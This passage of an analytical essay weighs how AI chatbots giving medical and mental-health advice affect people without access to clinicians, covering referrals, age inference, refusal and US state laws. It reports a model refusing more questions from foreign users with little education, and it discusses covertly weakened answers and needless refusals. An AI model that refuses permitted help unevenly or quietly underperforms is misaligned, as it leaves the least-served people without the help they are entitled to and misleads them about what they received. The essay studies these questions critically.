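An assistant can ask users a question even when the human service has no spare capacity. But if a user answers that the nearest clinic is full, the assistant must have something else to offer, or it will have wasted their time.

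### Advice that works without a professional

On medical, legal and financial questions, OpenAI wanted its models to provide information but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In its example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The recommended reply explains the usual cause, suggests standing up slowly, and advises consulting a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. Someone without a doctor can use everything except the last step. A fuller reply would list the symptoms that need emergency care and explain what a pharmacist or free clinic could do in the meantime.

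This reply helps people without a clinician most and works best when human services are full, although no wording can replace a blood test, a prescription or an operation. People who have a doctor may do worse if the reply reassures them enough that they don't go. That is why the table gives them a 4% rate of bad outcomes with this reply, compared with 2% when the assistant sends them to their doctor.

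Barnhart's more serious objection is that even correct information can encourage people to ration their medicine. Someone who can't afford a prescription might ask what happens if they take a dose eight hours late. If the answer suggests the immediate risk is low, they may start to delay or skip doses, which can be fatal in a disease such as diabetes. Barnhart also warns about people treating themselves, citing an American survey in which 43.6% of 564 respondents had used antibiotics without a prescription. Their reasons included the cost of seeing a doctor, a lack of insurance and a lack of transport. The survey shows that people without access to care already medicate themselves, but it was not about chatbots, so it doesn't show that AI makes them do it more.

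The answer about the late dose helps people who will run out of medicine whatever the assistant tells them, because they need to know the danger signs. But it harms people who could have got the full dose with some effort and now decide not to bother. A reply that explains the danger and lists ways to get the medicine cheaply would serve both groups better than one about timing alone.

### Inferring vulnerability or age

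An assistant can sometimes work out a person's circumstances without asking. Suppose 40% of askers without a clinician say they have nobody to see, and 2% of those with one say the same, perhaps because their practice has no appointments. If a quarter of all askers have no clinician, then 87% of those who mention the problem have none. Of those who don't mention it, 17% still have none, which is just above the one in six at which the first two replies in the table are equally good. A clear statement that someone can't see a doctor should therefore change the reply, but the assistant can infer very little from silence.

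Guessing a user's circumstances helps people who would never think to explain them, but harms people when the guess is wrong. Even a correct guess can do harm, as when Claude 3 Opus refused more questions from foreign users with little education. It is safer to use such guesses to add to an answer, for example by mentioning a free alternative to a paid service, and never to leave anything out. Where services are full, recognizing that someone is vulnerable won't get them an appointment, so the benefit depends on having a better answer to give them.

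Age is a special case, because developers and governments want chatbots to treat children differently. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. In New York, a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require companion chatbot providers to check age by several methods, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. At least one method must not rely on government identification, which should help people who have none. Providers must delete the age data after the check.

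Errors in guessing age could affect many adults. If 10% of users are under 18, and a system detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of adults, half of the people it flags will be adults. If the system partly judges age by writing style, it may disproportionately flag adults who write simply or in a second language. Developers could publish error rates for each group to show whether this happens. Teenagers can also lose out, because a more cautious mode that sends a 16-year-old to a counsellor protects them less if the counsellor has a long waiting list.

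### Referral to a human

A referral can do harm if it sounds like a dismissal. When a user says they might kill themselves, OpenAI counts it as a violation for the model to say only that it is not a therapist and refer them to one and to a helpline. The recommended reply also gives helpline details, but first acknowledges what the person is going through and suggests talking to someone they trust. The model should also never quit the conversation.

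Barnhart recommends "warm handoffs", in which the system connects the person to a human service. This helps people in danger if someone is there to respond. But Barnhart concedes that a handoff does not remove the reasons, such as cost, that led someone to ration their medicine. It can also fail for technical reasons, as when the Kenyan health chatbot lost a user's next message after referring her. An assistant should keep responding until a person has taken over.

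When a service is nearly full, referring more people can mean that fewer of those in danger get help. Suppose 1,000 users mention feeling low, 50 of them are in danger, and a crisis line can take 200 callers. If the assistant refers everyone, all of them call, and the line answers callers at random, only 10 of the 50 will get through. If it refers 250 people, including 45 of those in danger, 36 of them will get through. With unlimited capacity, referring everyone would be better, because the narrower rule misses five people in danger. A developer therefore can't set a good referral threshold without knowing how busy the service is, and the assistant should tell people what to do if nobody answers.

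Repeated referrals can also be tiresome for someone already on a waiting list. Anthropic lets users turn off suggestions of professional help by saying they just want to vent, provided there are no signs of risk. This makes it easier for them to keep talking, but it relies on the model to notice danger they may be hiding.

### Refusal

OpenAI ranks giving no answer below a correct answer, even a hedged one, but above a wrong answer. That ranking makes sense for people who can take the question to a professional, since a refusal may spare them from being misled. People without a good alternative may guess instead. In the earlier worked example, people with complex needs went wrong less than half as often with the tool as without it, so its wrong answers were a poor reason to refuse them.

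Refusing protects the developer from blame for bad advice. It does the most harm to people with no professional to turn to, and it is worst when the human service is full. Some refusals are still justified, especially where the answer could endanger other people or the assistant is more likely to be wrong than the person asking. In those cases the assistant should at least say that it is declining. Anthropic tells Claude not to give a deliberately weaker answer while implying that it is doing its best, although Claude need not give its reasons for declining. An open refusal lets people look elsewhere immediately, but they may not realise they need to if they get a quietly weakened answer.

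### Laws on AI therapy and companion chatbots

Some American states ban certain services outright. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a review on an app maker's website, counts six states with laws aimed at these chatbots, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. The lists may differ partly because Moen's review covers more than bans and leaves out laws that Moen could not read in an official source.

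Other laws regulate how a chatbot behaves but leave it available. Moen found twelve laws, in eleven states, that require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and refer people in crisis to help. New York's new law prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). California will require developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit.

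A rule against chatbots encouraging self-harm takes nothing useful away from a teenager on a waiting list, while a ban on AI therapy might. Limits on use are harder to judge. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the laws California passed in September to protect children include limits on chatbot sessions. Such limits affect heavy users most, and in Ueda's survey of adults, people with suicidal thoughts were more likely to be heavy users. A limit might protect a young person in that position from a harmful dependence, or cut them off in the middle of a crisis.

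### Complement or substitute?

Barnhart makes the most detailed case for restriction, arguing that AI should complement human care, not replace it. People without a doctor have nobody to catch a chatbot's mistakes. A chatbot may also sound so caring and knowledgeable that people stop looking for real treatment. Over time, politicians could put off spending on clinics, staff and insurance because chatbots appear to be meeting people's needs. Some patients would then have only AI, while others would have a doctor who uses it.

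Barnhart would stop people using ChatGPT Health to judge how urgently they need care until its accuracy passes a set threshold, but does not propose abolishing health chatbots. The main evidence is the tool's high error rate in emergencies, which comes from only two scenarios. Barnhart acknowledges that some of the expected harms, including false reassurance, are not yet fully established. To support the claim that AI works best when experts use it, Barnhart cites a productivity experiment, which is weak evidence about medical advice.

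The argument against withdrawing the tool is that doing so harms the people with the fewest alternatives. If they have no doctor, their own guesses go uncorrected just as the chatbot's mistakes do. Any accuracy threshold should therefore depend on how well people would do without the tool, as Laura Adams recommends. Anthropic's warning that unhelpfulness has downsides supports the same conclusion. The reforms that Barnhart recommends, such as mobile clinics and compulsory rural training for medical students, would take time. Meanwhile, more than 150 rural American hospitals have closed or stopped admitting inpatients since 2010. Barnhart also cites an estimate that 4.8 million more people would be uninsured in 2026 if Congress let insurance subsidies lapse, as it did at the end of 2025.

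Supporters of restriction can reply that a chatbot may be worse than nothing if it delays treatment, as it may have done for the woman with chest tightness. They can add that these people lack care because of political choices, which a cheap substitute makes easier to defend. Their opponents can answer that banning the substitute would not fund any clinics.

Much of this disagreement is about facts, most importantly the net benefit of these systems for people who have no professional help. The Therabot trial's positive result supports keeping such tools available, but the trial left out many of the people at greatest risk.

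It also matters where people go when they lose a service. Suppose that a therapy chatbot lowers people's depression scores by 2 points compared with no help, and a therapist lowers them by 4. If a ban sends some users to therapists and leaves the rest with nothing, users are better off on average only if more than half of them find a therapist. If the chatbot makes people's depression worse, the ban helps even if none of them find one. Rare disasters such as suicides need to be counted separately, because they could outweigh a small average improvement.

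Researchers could use the state bans to find out, by comparing therapy appointments and emergency visits for self-harm among people without insurance in states with and without a ban, before and after it took effect. They would also need to measure how many people switch from therapy apps to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, because switching could make the ban appear to have little effect. It will be harder to learn whether AI leads governments to neglect human services. Places where chatbot use grows fastest may already have been losing clinics, so a decline in services there would not show that AI was the cause.
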